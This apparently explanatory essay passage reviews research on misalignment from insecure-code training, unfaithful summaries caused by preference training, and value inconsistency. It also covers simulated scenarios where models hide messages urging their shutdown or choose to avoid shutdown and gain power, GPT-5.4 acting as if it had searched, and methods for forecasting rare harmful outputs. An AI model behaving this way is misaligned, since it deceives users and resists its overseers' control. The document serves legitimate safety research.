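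Selection explains the coherent malice in GPT-4o better than damage does. Both may occur in other models, since harsh training can strengthen one character and degrade the network. The feature evidence comes from one model, and the models that Schreiber and Goldstein compared could differ in how they fail.

Selection could also explain an effect of model size. In the earlier case of the careful and the malicious programmer, one insecure training example raised the malicious character's weight from 2% to about 50%. Suppose a small model makes more mistakes, so that even its careful character leaves a security hole 20% of the time instead of 1%. The same example then raises the malicious character's weight to only 5%, because insecure code is weaker evidence of malice. After five examples, the weight reaches 67%. A small model should therefore change later than a large one, but still change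 if training continues.

The saved copies partly fit this prediction. DeepSeek V3.1 stayed safe until step 8 of 40 in both runs, and Qwen 3 235B until steps 12 and 24. The smaller base models stayed safe longer, Llama 70B until step 28 and Qwen 30B until step 32. But the base version of DeepSeek stayed safe until step 36 despite its size, and the learning rate differed between models. Training the small models for several times as long would be a better test. If they eventually became coherently malicious, the threshold at 200 billion parameters would mostly reflect how quickly models learn. If they only became incoherent, the larger models would probably have a latent character that the small ones lack.

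## Is size the cause, or the training that comes after pretraining?

After the same training on insecure code, DeepSeek V3.1 became far more misaligned than Qwen 3 4B, but size is only one of the differences between them. Two companies trained them on different text and used different post-training. Comparing models from one family removes only some of these differences. For example, developers often teach small models to imitate large ones, and may tune the rest of post-training separately for each size. A wider gap between latent and default behavior in the larger model could come from its size, its training, or a combination in which the same training has more effect on a larger network.

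To separate these explanations, researchers need checkpoints from at least two sizes of a model, saved at the same points during post-training. Companies rarely release these, but the Allen Institute for AI has released them for Tulu 3 and OLMo 3. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study how models summarize documents that contradict what the models have learned.

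### Two documents that differ in one claim

The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which averages 264 words and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study, so only the claim differs. In one pair, the "confirming" document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, and the "opposing" document concludes that they should sleep on their stomachs.

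The prompt asks for a one-sentence summary. A faithful summary reports the document's claim even if it is false. It may add a separate note that the claim is wrong, but a summary that softens, corrects or reverses the claim counts as unfaithful, and so does a refusal. A second model judged the summaries, and in a check of 100 cases it always agreed with the majority of five human raters on whether a summary was faithful. The main measure is

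$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{faithful rate on confirming documents} - \text{faithful rate on opposing documents}.$$

Llama 3.1 8B was faithful to 97.1% of the confirming documents and 89.9% of the opposing ones, a FaithGap of 7.2 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 95.7% and 69.6%, a FaithGap of 26.1 points.

The FaithGap is related to the gap between elicited and default behavior but isn't the same, because it compares default behavior on two kinds of document. The high rate on confirming documents shows that the model can summarize text of this form, so its failures on opposing documents are unlikely to come from a lack of skill.

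The larger model had the wider FaithGap in all five open families that Zahraei and colleagues tested. Across developers, larger models don't always have wider gaps. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, had a FaithGap of 15.8, well below Llama 70B's. The widest was 32.3, in Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose size is not public.

### The gap after each stage of training

Post-training for Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 has three main stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate sample answers. The next stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. Write $y_w$ for the better answer, $y_l$ for the worse one, $\pi$ for the probability that the model now gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ for the probability before DPO began. The training reduces

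$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve used earlier and $\beta$ is a constant that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The expression falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. SFT shows the model only what to write, while DPO also shows it what to avoid. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

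The table gives the FaithGap in points after each stage.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Added by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 | 19.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 27.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 | 12.4 |

In Tulu 3, most of the FaithGap appears during preference training, and size matters only by increasing the effect of that training. If size alone widened the gap, the 70B model would have had a wider one than the small model after SFT, but its gap was 2.1 points narrower, a difference small enough to be chance. DPO then widened the gap by 19.8 points in the small model and 27.0 in the 70B model.

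OLMo 3 doesn't fit this account as well. After SFT, its larger model already had a FaithGap 7.3 points wider than its smaller model's. SFT is part of post-training, and Zahraei and colleagues did not measure the FaithGap of any base model, so we can't tell whether pretraining or SFT produced that difference.

DPO added 7.2 points more to the larger model than to the smaller one in Tulu 3, and 6.1 points more in OLMo 3. With 940 pairs, chance would rarely produce differences this large. Zahraei and colleagues also tested the models without a system prompt and with a prompt that asked for reasoning before the summary. Across both families and all combinations of these settings, DPO added more to the larger model in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was Tulu 3 with reasoning and no system prompt.

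The result for OLMo 3, however, depends on the scale of measurement. On the log-odds scale used earlier to correct for ceilings, DPO lowered the faithful rate on opposing documents by 0.92 in the 7B model and 0.93 in the 32B. The 32B model's rate fell by more points because it started lower on the curve, where the same log-odds shift produces a larger drop. In Tulu 3, the shift was still larger in the bigger model, at 1.93 compared with 1.30. So only Tulu 3 provides good evidence that size amplifies the effect of DPO. Even there, the cause might be a difference in training data, because developers often build preference pairs partly from a model's own answers, which differ between sizes.

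Post-training alone can change the gap substantially. Tulu 3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant come from the same base model, but their final FaithGaps are 23.2 and 7.2. That 16-point difference is almost as large as the 18.9-point difference between Meta's 8B and 70B assistants. The two developers' assistants are closer at 70B, where Tulu's gap is 31.4 and Meta's is 26.1.

### Why preference training would have this effect

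Zahraei and colleagues suspect that many preference pairs penalize an answer for repeating a harmful claim, even when the user asked only what a document says. To test the role of safety training, they ran the Tulu 3 procedure themselves on the 8B base model, once with the usual data and once without examples in which the assistant refuses, warns or softens its answer. The FaithGap was 9.7 points after SFT and 21.8 after DPO with the usual data, compared with 8.7 and 20.2 without those examples.

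Safety examples therefore explain only a small part of the overall gap at this size. They mattered more on documents about health misinformation, false science and social stereotypes, where removing them raised the model's rate of faithful answers after DPO by 7.5 points. On mathematics and plain facts, removing them made the model slightly less faithful. A general preference for correct answers may explain the gap there. Zahraei and colleagues used the Tulu 3 reward model to score faithful and unfaithful responses to documents with plain factual errors, and the unfaithful ones tended to score higher.

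DPO can widen the gap by very different amounts, depending on which answers are marked as better in its training pairs. When the researchers repeated the DPO stage with faithful summaries of opposing documents marked as the better answers, the FaithGap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

Size could contribute by giving the model more knowledge. A model that never learned where infants should sleep has no basis for changing the document's advice. Larger models have more knowledge, and Kukreja and colleagues found that they are harder to mislead with false claims, even among base models. The FaithGap was also close to zero on contested questions, such as whether neuroscience can fully explain consciousness, where a model presumably hasn't learned a firm answer. On this account, pretraining supplies the knowledge, and preference training makes the model apply it where the user didn't ask for it.

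DPO also made the errors harder to notice. On safety-related documents, Tulu 3 70B reversed the claim without comment in 6.2% of its summaries after SFT and in 46.9% after DPO. Such reversals may be rare with ordinary text. Zahraei and colleagues also gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. The models were unfaithful to 37–46% of them, but almost always hedged the claim instead of reversing it. The posts were much shorter than the invented studies and stated their claims less forcefully.

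### Can a prompt bring the faithful summary back?

We can't tell from the FaithGap alone whether faithful reporting remains latent after DPO. We also need an elicited rate. Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to report only what the document states and leave out its own knowledge, opinions and judgments. The table shows the percentage of summaries of opposing documents that were faithful, with and without this instruction, for fully trained models.

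| Model | Default | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.9 | 87.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 86.8 | 17.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 73.2 | 68.0 | −5.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 65.2 | 78.5 | 13.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 86.8 | 93.5 | 6.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75.9 | 88.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7 | 80.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.0 | 93.5 | 8.5 |

In all four families, the instruction helped the larger model more, so by this measure the gap between latent and default behavior widens with size. The two Llama models are faithful about equally often with the instruction, but the gap is wider at 70B because that model's default rate is 20 points lower. The reason is different for stored facts, where larger models gained both stored and recalled knowledge.

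The comparison for Gemma 3 12B is misleading. Without the instruction, the model often reported a claim faithfully and then added a separate disclaimer, and these responses were counted as faithful. When the instruction forbade disclaimers, the model began altering the claims instead. Its negative result therefore reflects a poorly chosen instruction more than a lack of latent ability.

Asking Llama 70B to reason first reduced its faithful rate on opposing documents from 69.6% to 54.3%. Reasoning may give the model more opportunity to judge the claim. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's written reasoning on opposing documents, the model argued that the document was untrustworthy and used this to justify not reporting it as written.

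The instruction restores only part of the faithfulness that DPO suppressed. Without a system prompt, the 70B Tulu model after SFT was faithful to 92.9% of opposing documents by default and 96.4% with the instruction. After DPO, the rates were 68.1% and 76.4%. DPO lowered the default rate by 25 points and the elicited rate by 20. Either DPO removed most of the lost faithfulness, or it made that faithfulness harder to elicit with a prompt.

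Two results suggest that the behavior is still there. Zahraei and colleagues compared Gemma 3 27B's internal activity on confirming and opposing versions of the same documents, and found that the difference lay mostly along one direction. Steering the model along that direction raised its faithful rate from 76% to 93%. In a set of 30 cases, removing the difference made 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries faithful. This is good evidence for one model, but Gemma 3 27B had one of the narrower FaithGaps among the larger models, and an instruction already helped it.

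The other result comes from OLMo 3 7B. The researchers sampled 128 summaries per document from the final model, kept the documents that had produced both faithful and unfaithful ones, and scored every summary $y$ of document $x$ with copies of the model from each stage of training:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\left[\ln P(y \mid x) - \ln P(y)\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the summary. The score measures how much the document raises the summary's probability. Faithful summaries scored higher than unfaithful ones more than half the time at every stage, including after DPO, although the share fell on safety-related documents. The final model could therefore still produce faithful summaries of these documents, and usually gave them the better score. But the researchers had dropped the documents for which no faithful summary appeared in 128 attempts, which are the cases where the behavior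 is most likely to be gone.

The most informative test would be to fine-tune the model lightly after DPO on a few faithful summaries. If twenty examples restored the old rate on new documents, the behavior would almost certainly have been latent. The experiment with rebuilt preference pairs started from the copy saved before DPO, so it shows that better data can prevent much of the loss, but it doesn't test whether the loss can be reversed.

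### What models say they value and what they choose

A model's preferences are another place to look for a gap in propensity. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the values that 24 models endorse with the choices they make. To measure stated preferences, they asked which of two values matters more, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For revealed preferences, they had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. Each method produces a ranking of the values, and the agreement between rankings is

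$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of value $i$ and $n$ is 16. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

The result depended heavily on whether the models could give a neutral answer ("equal preference" or "depends"). When they had to choose a side every time, agreement for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the models could answer neutrally on the questions about values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When they could answer neutrally in both, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models.

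Mahajan and colleagues then checked whether more capable models were more consistent, using a combined benchmark score available for 16 of the models.

| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between capability and agreement | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −0.20 | 0.47 |
| Only in questions about values | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| In both | −0.04 | 0.88 |

Only the middle method suggests that the gap between words and choices narrows as models improve; the other two show no relationship. The middle method's result is also weak, because it is the best of three attempts and an ordinary linear correlation on the same data was 0.42 ($p = 0.11$).

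The rankings ignore neutral answers, which explains part of the instability. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that answers "depends" for 90% of them leaves only 12 comparisons for ranking all 16. In that case, low agreement may mean only that the model has no fixed ranking. Giving models their own stated ranking in the system prompt didn't reliably increase agreement, and in the Claude models it consistently reduced it. Stated values therefore may not reliably predict what a prompt can make a model do.

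### Pressure, instructions and capability

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied actions more directly. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They varied 12 features of each scenario and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six features, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goals and the humans' goals, were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own aims. The other six included the date and general instructions about how to behave.

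They modeled the probability of an unsanctioned action as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-b - c_1(F_1) - \cdots - c_{12}(F_{12})\right)},$$

where $b$ is a baseline for the model and scenario, and $c_i$ is the effect of feature $F_i$. This measures how far each feature moves a model from its baseline, and it treats a rise from 1% to 2% as about equal to one from 33% to 50%. The measure suits comparisons between models with very different default rates.

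Strategic features accounted for roughly half of what the formula could explain, and their share showed no clear trend across four groups of increasingly capable models. This result concerns the causes of the behavior, not whether stronger and weaker models misbehave equally often. Järviniemi and colleagues deliberately avoided comparing overall rates.

A conflict between the model's goals and the humans' goals did increase unsanctioned actions more in the more capable groups. This may not mean the gap is widening, because the largest effects came from the Claude 4.5 models, especially in a scenario where the user asked the assistant to send an urgent email about a purchase. When goals conflicted, these models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email. That counted as unsanctioned, though Järviniemi and colleagues think the reason may have been harmless.

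The groups also differ in who built the models. Anthropic made one of the eleven models in the two weakest groups but seven of the twelve in the two strongest, so a habit common to Anthropic's models would look like an effect of capability. Developers' models do differ in such habits. For example, irrelevant filler text increased unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and barely changed it in Google's. Järviniemi and colleagues consider their comparisons between models inconclusive.

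### What scale means at the frontier

The comparisons by size above all use models with published parameter counts. Developers of frontier models usually keep that number secret, so observers often use training compute or release date instead, but both are poor substitutes. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a budget of $10^{26}$ operations could train a model with 200 billion parameters on about 83 trillion tokens, or one with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion.

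Willison (2025) quoted a statement that, according to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used less than $10^{26}$ operations and future models would be much bigger. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's own disclosure, that most Claude models released in 2026 still used less than that. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the total includes post-training, and a reply there notes that the very largest models could still have used more. Anthropic attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, so a new generation can be far more capable without a matching increase in compute.

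Post-training has changed as well. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the best models with a combined score from many benchmarks. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI notes that the faster progress roughly coincides with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Successive generations may therefore differ more in post-training than in size.

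The answer differs for capability and propensity. Snell and colleagues used pretraining loss to predict when prompting and fine-tuning start to work on a task. Loss reflects better data and algorithms as well as size, so a trend stated in terms of loss is more likely to carry over to new generations of models than one stated in parameters. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless.

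For a propensity such as faithful reporting, the base model's loss would not reflect the training stages that mattered most. The Tulu 3 8B model's FaithGap more than quadrupled during DPO, while its size and its base model's loss stayed the same. A larger successor could easily have a narrower gap than today's models if its developers included faithful summaries of false documents among the preferred answers. Knowing what those preference pairs reward would help more in predicting the model's behavior than knowing how many parameters it has.

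## How can behavior too rare to appear in tests be forecast?

A developer who knows exactly what a model's training rewarded can still miss very rare behavior. Suppose a model does something harmful in one request out of a million. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of showing it even once, since $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.001$. A tester would need about 3 million requests for a 95% chance of seeing a single case. If people then send the model a billion requests, the behavior should occur about 1,000 times. It is part of the model's default behavior, because ordinary requests produce it, but a small test will probably miss it, just as it would miss behavior that appears only under elicitation.

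A behavior might occur at a rate of one in a million because one request in a million triggers it every time, or because every request has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it. Most real cases probably lie in between, with a few requests far more likely to trigger it than the rest.

### From a small test to a forecast

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this uneven spread to predict the worst cases. For each query $x$, they measure the elicitation probability $p(x)$, the chance that the model's reply shows the behavior. A refusal shows only that the behavior didn't happen that time, whereas $p(x)$ shows how likely it was. Hydrologists do something similar when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of ordinary river levels.

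Researchers can sometimes measure $p(x)$ without seeing the behavior. The probability that a model writes one particular sentence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Ten tokens at 10% each give a probability of $10^{-10}$, which would take billions of samples to measure directly. Jones and colleagues calculated this product for fixed sentences that contained part of a dangerous answer. Because a model can give the same information in many other words, they also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled hundreds of replies per query.

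They then convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which spreads out very small probabilities. A probability of $10^{-6}$ has a score of −2.63, $10^{-4}$ has −2.22 and 0.5 has 0.37. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share is often close to a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

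Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for about one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest for about one in 100. Setting $S = 1/n$ and solving gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and converting it back gives a probability:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = \exp\!\left(-e^{-Q(n)}\right).$$

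In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is $10^{-4}$, the tenth highest is $10^{-6}$, and the scores between them lie on the line. This gives $a = -5.68$ and $b = -19.5$, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p_n$ by two thirds.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that one query in that number exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 0.0001% |
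| 1,000 (from the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 45% |

The tester would almost certainly have seen no harmful replies. Yet among a million queries, the worst one should produce a harmful reply about once in 15 attempts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of only three types of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel, each fixed increase in value cuts the share of draws above that value by the same factor, so the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line. A model's scores need not be of this type. Jones and colleagues motivate the choice of the Gumbel by analogy with how smoothly a model's prediction error falls as developers add training compute, but the main support for it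 is that the forecasts often work.

The same line can also predict how common queries above a given danger level will be, and the chance that at least one reply shows the behavior when the model answers each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - p(x_i)\right).$$

If a million independent queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a behavior, the chance that at least one of them produces it is about 63%.

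### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

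The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Given that average, this implies that the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests helped, and 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

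The errors were much smaller when Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, though these forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries and involved much larger probabilities. In cases where no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing the information but a query in the larger set did, the method predicted that one would 75% of the time.

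Another experiment tested forecasts of misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 in cases where no system prompt in the test had raised that probability above 50%. A model's choices between two options may be a poor guide to what it does with real tools.

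In all these experiments, the larger set was at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion queries covers six orders of magnitude, and they checked at most about three.

### When the line is wrong

The method assumes that test queries resemble the queries people will send, that the line stays straight beyond the test, and that the model and its settings don't change. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when these assumptions fail.

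The most serious problem is a rare kind of query that the test doesn't contain. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion real prompts will include about a hundred. The ten highest test scores then come only from common kinds of prompt, so a line fitted to them can't reveal the rare kind. Usage can also change after release, as attackers adapt and people find new uses.

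The line may also bend. The forecast is too low if high scores become rarer more slowly than the line implies, and too high if scores approach a ceiling. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when the true line is straight, fitting it to ten points gives forecasts that are too high on average, because of how chance affects the top few scores. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues found a slight tendency to overestimate that grew with the length of the forecast.

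Further training can change the line entirely. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned a small Qwen 3 model to make its worst failures easier to predict, in a game where users try to extract a password. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A developer therefore has to repeat the measurements after each round of training, and probably after changing the system prompt.

### Cheaper measurements and checks against real use

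Measuring small probabilities by sampling whole replies is expensive. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied shortcuts in small models and found that importance sampling worked best. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied it to full replies. They steer the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample $k$ replies $y_i$ from that version, and correct for how much likelier it made each one:

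$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 250 of 500 replies are harmful and that their average correction is 1/5,000. The estimate is then $0.5 \times 1/5{,}000$, or one in 10,000. Five hundred ordinary samples would have had only a 5% chance of containing even one such reply. In practice, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

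Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend the outputs of a model with those of a copy that no longer refuses. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, starting with blends that comply often, and extrapolate the trend to the original model. For Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to identify which prompts would ever get the model to comply.

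Both methods need access to the model's internals or output probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme replies, generates similar prompts and repeats. If each round keeps the top 10%, the probability that a random prompt produces a reply beyond the fourth cutoff is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 replies to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long output. But the prompts are strings of tokens drawn from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often this happens in real use.

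OpenAI has checked forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted bad replies directly instead of extrapolating. Across 60 forecasts for three GPT-5 models, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on how often it used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

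Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded, and less to changes in what users asked. Realistic queries are not enough if the surrounding software behaves differently. Direct counting can also miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Extrapolating from elicitation probabilities could in principle forecast such failures, but nobody seems to have checked such a forecast against a real deployment.

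### A test across model sizes

All of these methods extrapolate from few queries to many for one model. Because $a$ and $b$ have to be measured again for each model, the methods don't extrapolate from small models to large ones. But comparing $a$ and $b$ across models of different sizes could show whether the gap between latent and default behavior widens with size.

Researchers would choose a model family with several sizes and similar post-training, and give every size the same 100,000 ordinary queries. For each behavior on a fixed list, they would measure the elicitation probability of every query, fit the line to 1,000 of them and check it on the rest. The default rate $d$ is the average probability over all the queries. If researchers elicit the behavior by searching $n$ queries for the most effective one, the elicited rate is roughly $p_n$, and the absolute gap is $p_n - d$. The gap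 widens with size if it is larger in larger models at the same $n$. Researchers could calculate the breadth of the gap from the same data.

A small test could miss such a trend. Suppose the invented model in the table above is the large one, and a small model has the same highest probability in the test, $10^{-4}$, but a tenth highest of $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-6}$. The small model looks slightly worse in the test, but its forecast at a million queries is 0.9%, compared with 6.5% for the large model, because the small model's line rises more slowly.

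The comparison must use the same queries for every model size. Pernice and Aranguri point out that the regularity Jones and colleagues found may reflect how much the prompts vary in harmfulness more than how the model's outputs vary. Every size must also be capable of the behaviors tested, such as choosing between two stated options. Otherwise $p_n$ could rise just because larger models know more chemistry. The comparison should also include the base models, to separate out the effect of post-training.

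Schwarzer and Niekum ran the nearest existing experiment. They drew test sets of 44 prompts from 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic, gave them to 11 models, and measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The table shows how many times higher the actual worst probability was than the forecast, at whichever deployment size gave the largest typical shortfall.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Actual worst probability divided by forecast |
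|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 8, 46, 26, 26, 28, 19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.27, 1, 4, 12, 27 | 55, 5, 34, 160, 246 |

Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that the shortfall has no general trend with model size. It grows steadily in Gemma 3 from 1 billion parameters upward, but not in Qwen 3. These figures measure how misleading a small test is, not the gap itself, so a model could have a very wide gap and still follow the line perfectly. The offensive words counted also differed between models.

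Angell and colleagues compared the gap itself across models, though they sampled the same queries repeatedly instead of searching for worse ones. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and counted how many requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Llama 3.2 1B, the share rose from 16.6% with a single reply to 99.5% with 10,000. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. The absolute gap is narrower in the larger model, at 72 points compared with 83, but the relative gap is wider. Of the requests that produced a harmful reply within 10,000 samples, a tester who saw one reply per request would miss 98% with the 8B model, compared with 83% with the 1B model.

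Two models from different Llama releases can't establish a trend, and models of similar size from other developers varied widely. Qwen2.5 7B reached 63.9% after 10,000 replies, while OLMo 3 7B reached only 17.9%. Errors by the judging model could also inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce harm after 10,000 replies. OLMo 3's low figure suggests the judge's error rate was at most about one in 50,000 on that model's replies, but it might be higher on replies written in another style.

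## How well do tests predict what frontier systems do in use?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to forecast the most anyone could get it to do, how reliably it will do ordinary things, and how often it will do something unwanted. A wide gap between latent and default behavior makes all three harder to forecast. Default scores will understate the model's peak ability, and someone may discover abilities after release that the tests missed. Scores from strong elicitation will overstate what people get from a plain request. A low default rate of unwanted behavior is reassuring only while the model stays in conditions like those of the test.

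With a narrow gap, one score could serve for both peak ability and typical performance. Rare failures would be no easier to see.

### Margins for what tests miss

Developers publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. In the earliest versions, developers dealt with missed abilities by calling for strong elicitation and planning to act before a model reached the dangerous level. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) called for testing versions of a model fine-tuned for the misuse in question, with no safeguards in place. In its first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and to set warning levels below the dangerous ones. In its first Responsible Scaling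 Policy (September 2023), Anthropic planned tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold safety margin.

All three companies have revised these documents, but the numbers still illustrate how the gap affects the margin a developer needs. If a model's effective compute can grow fourfold between tests, a sixfold margin leaves a factor of 1.5 for abilities that the last test missed. The forecasts by Snell and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can be worth about a fourfold increase in compute on some tasks. A developer that tested with prompts alone would then need about a sixteenfold margin to cover both. If elicitation is worth more compute in larger models, the margin has to increase with model size.

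Anthropic's July 2026 policy defines at least one threshold without a test score. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold applies when Anthropic sees or expects AI progress to run twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI's own work is a plausible cause. Failed elicitation can't hide an acceleration that has already happened. But unless the company forecasts well, it learns of the acceleration only once it is under way. In early November 2026, Anthropic said that it might soon cross this threshold, and Cotra argued that it already had.

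### When the hardest tasks are too easy

METR measures a model's peak ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix obvious faults. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set and fit a curve of its chance of success against task length.

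The choice of scaffold affects test results. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both the old and new systems. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old one. o3's estimated time horizon fell from 94 minutes under the old system to 78 under the new one.

A more serious problem is that fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails. By January 2026, METR had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had estimated the human time for 26 of those instead of measuring it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

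METR's next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced harder tasks and found time horizons of up to 27 hours in public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth rate is probably more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

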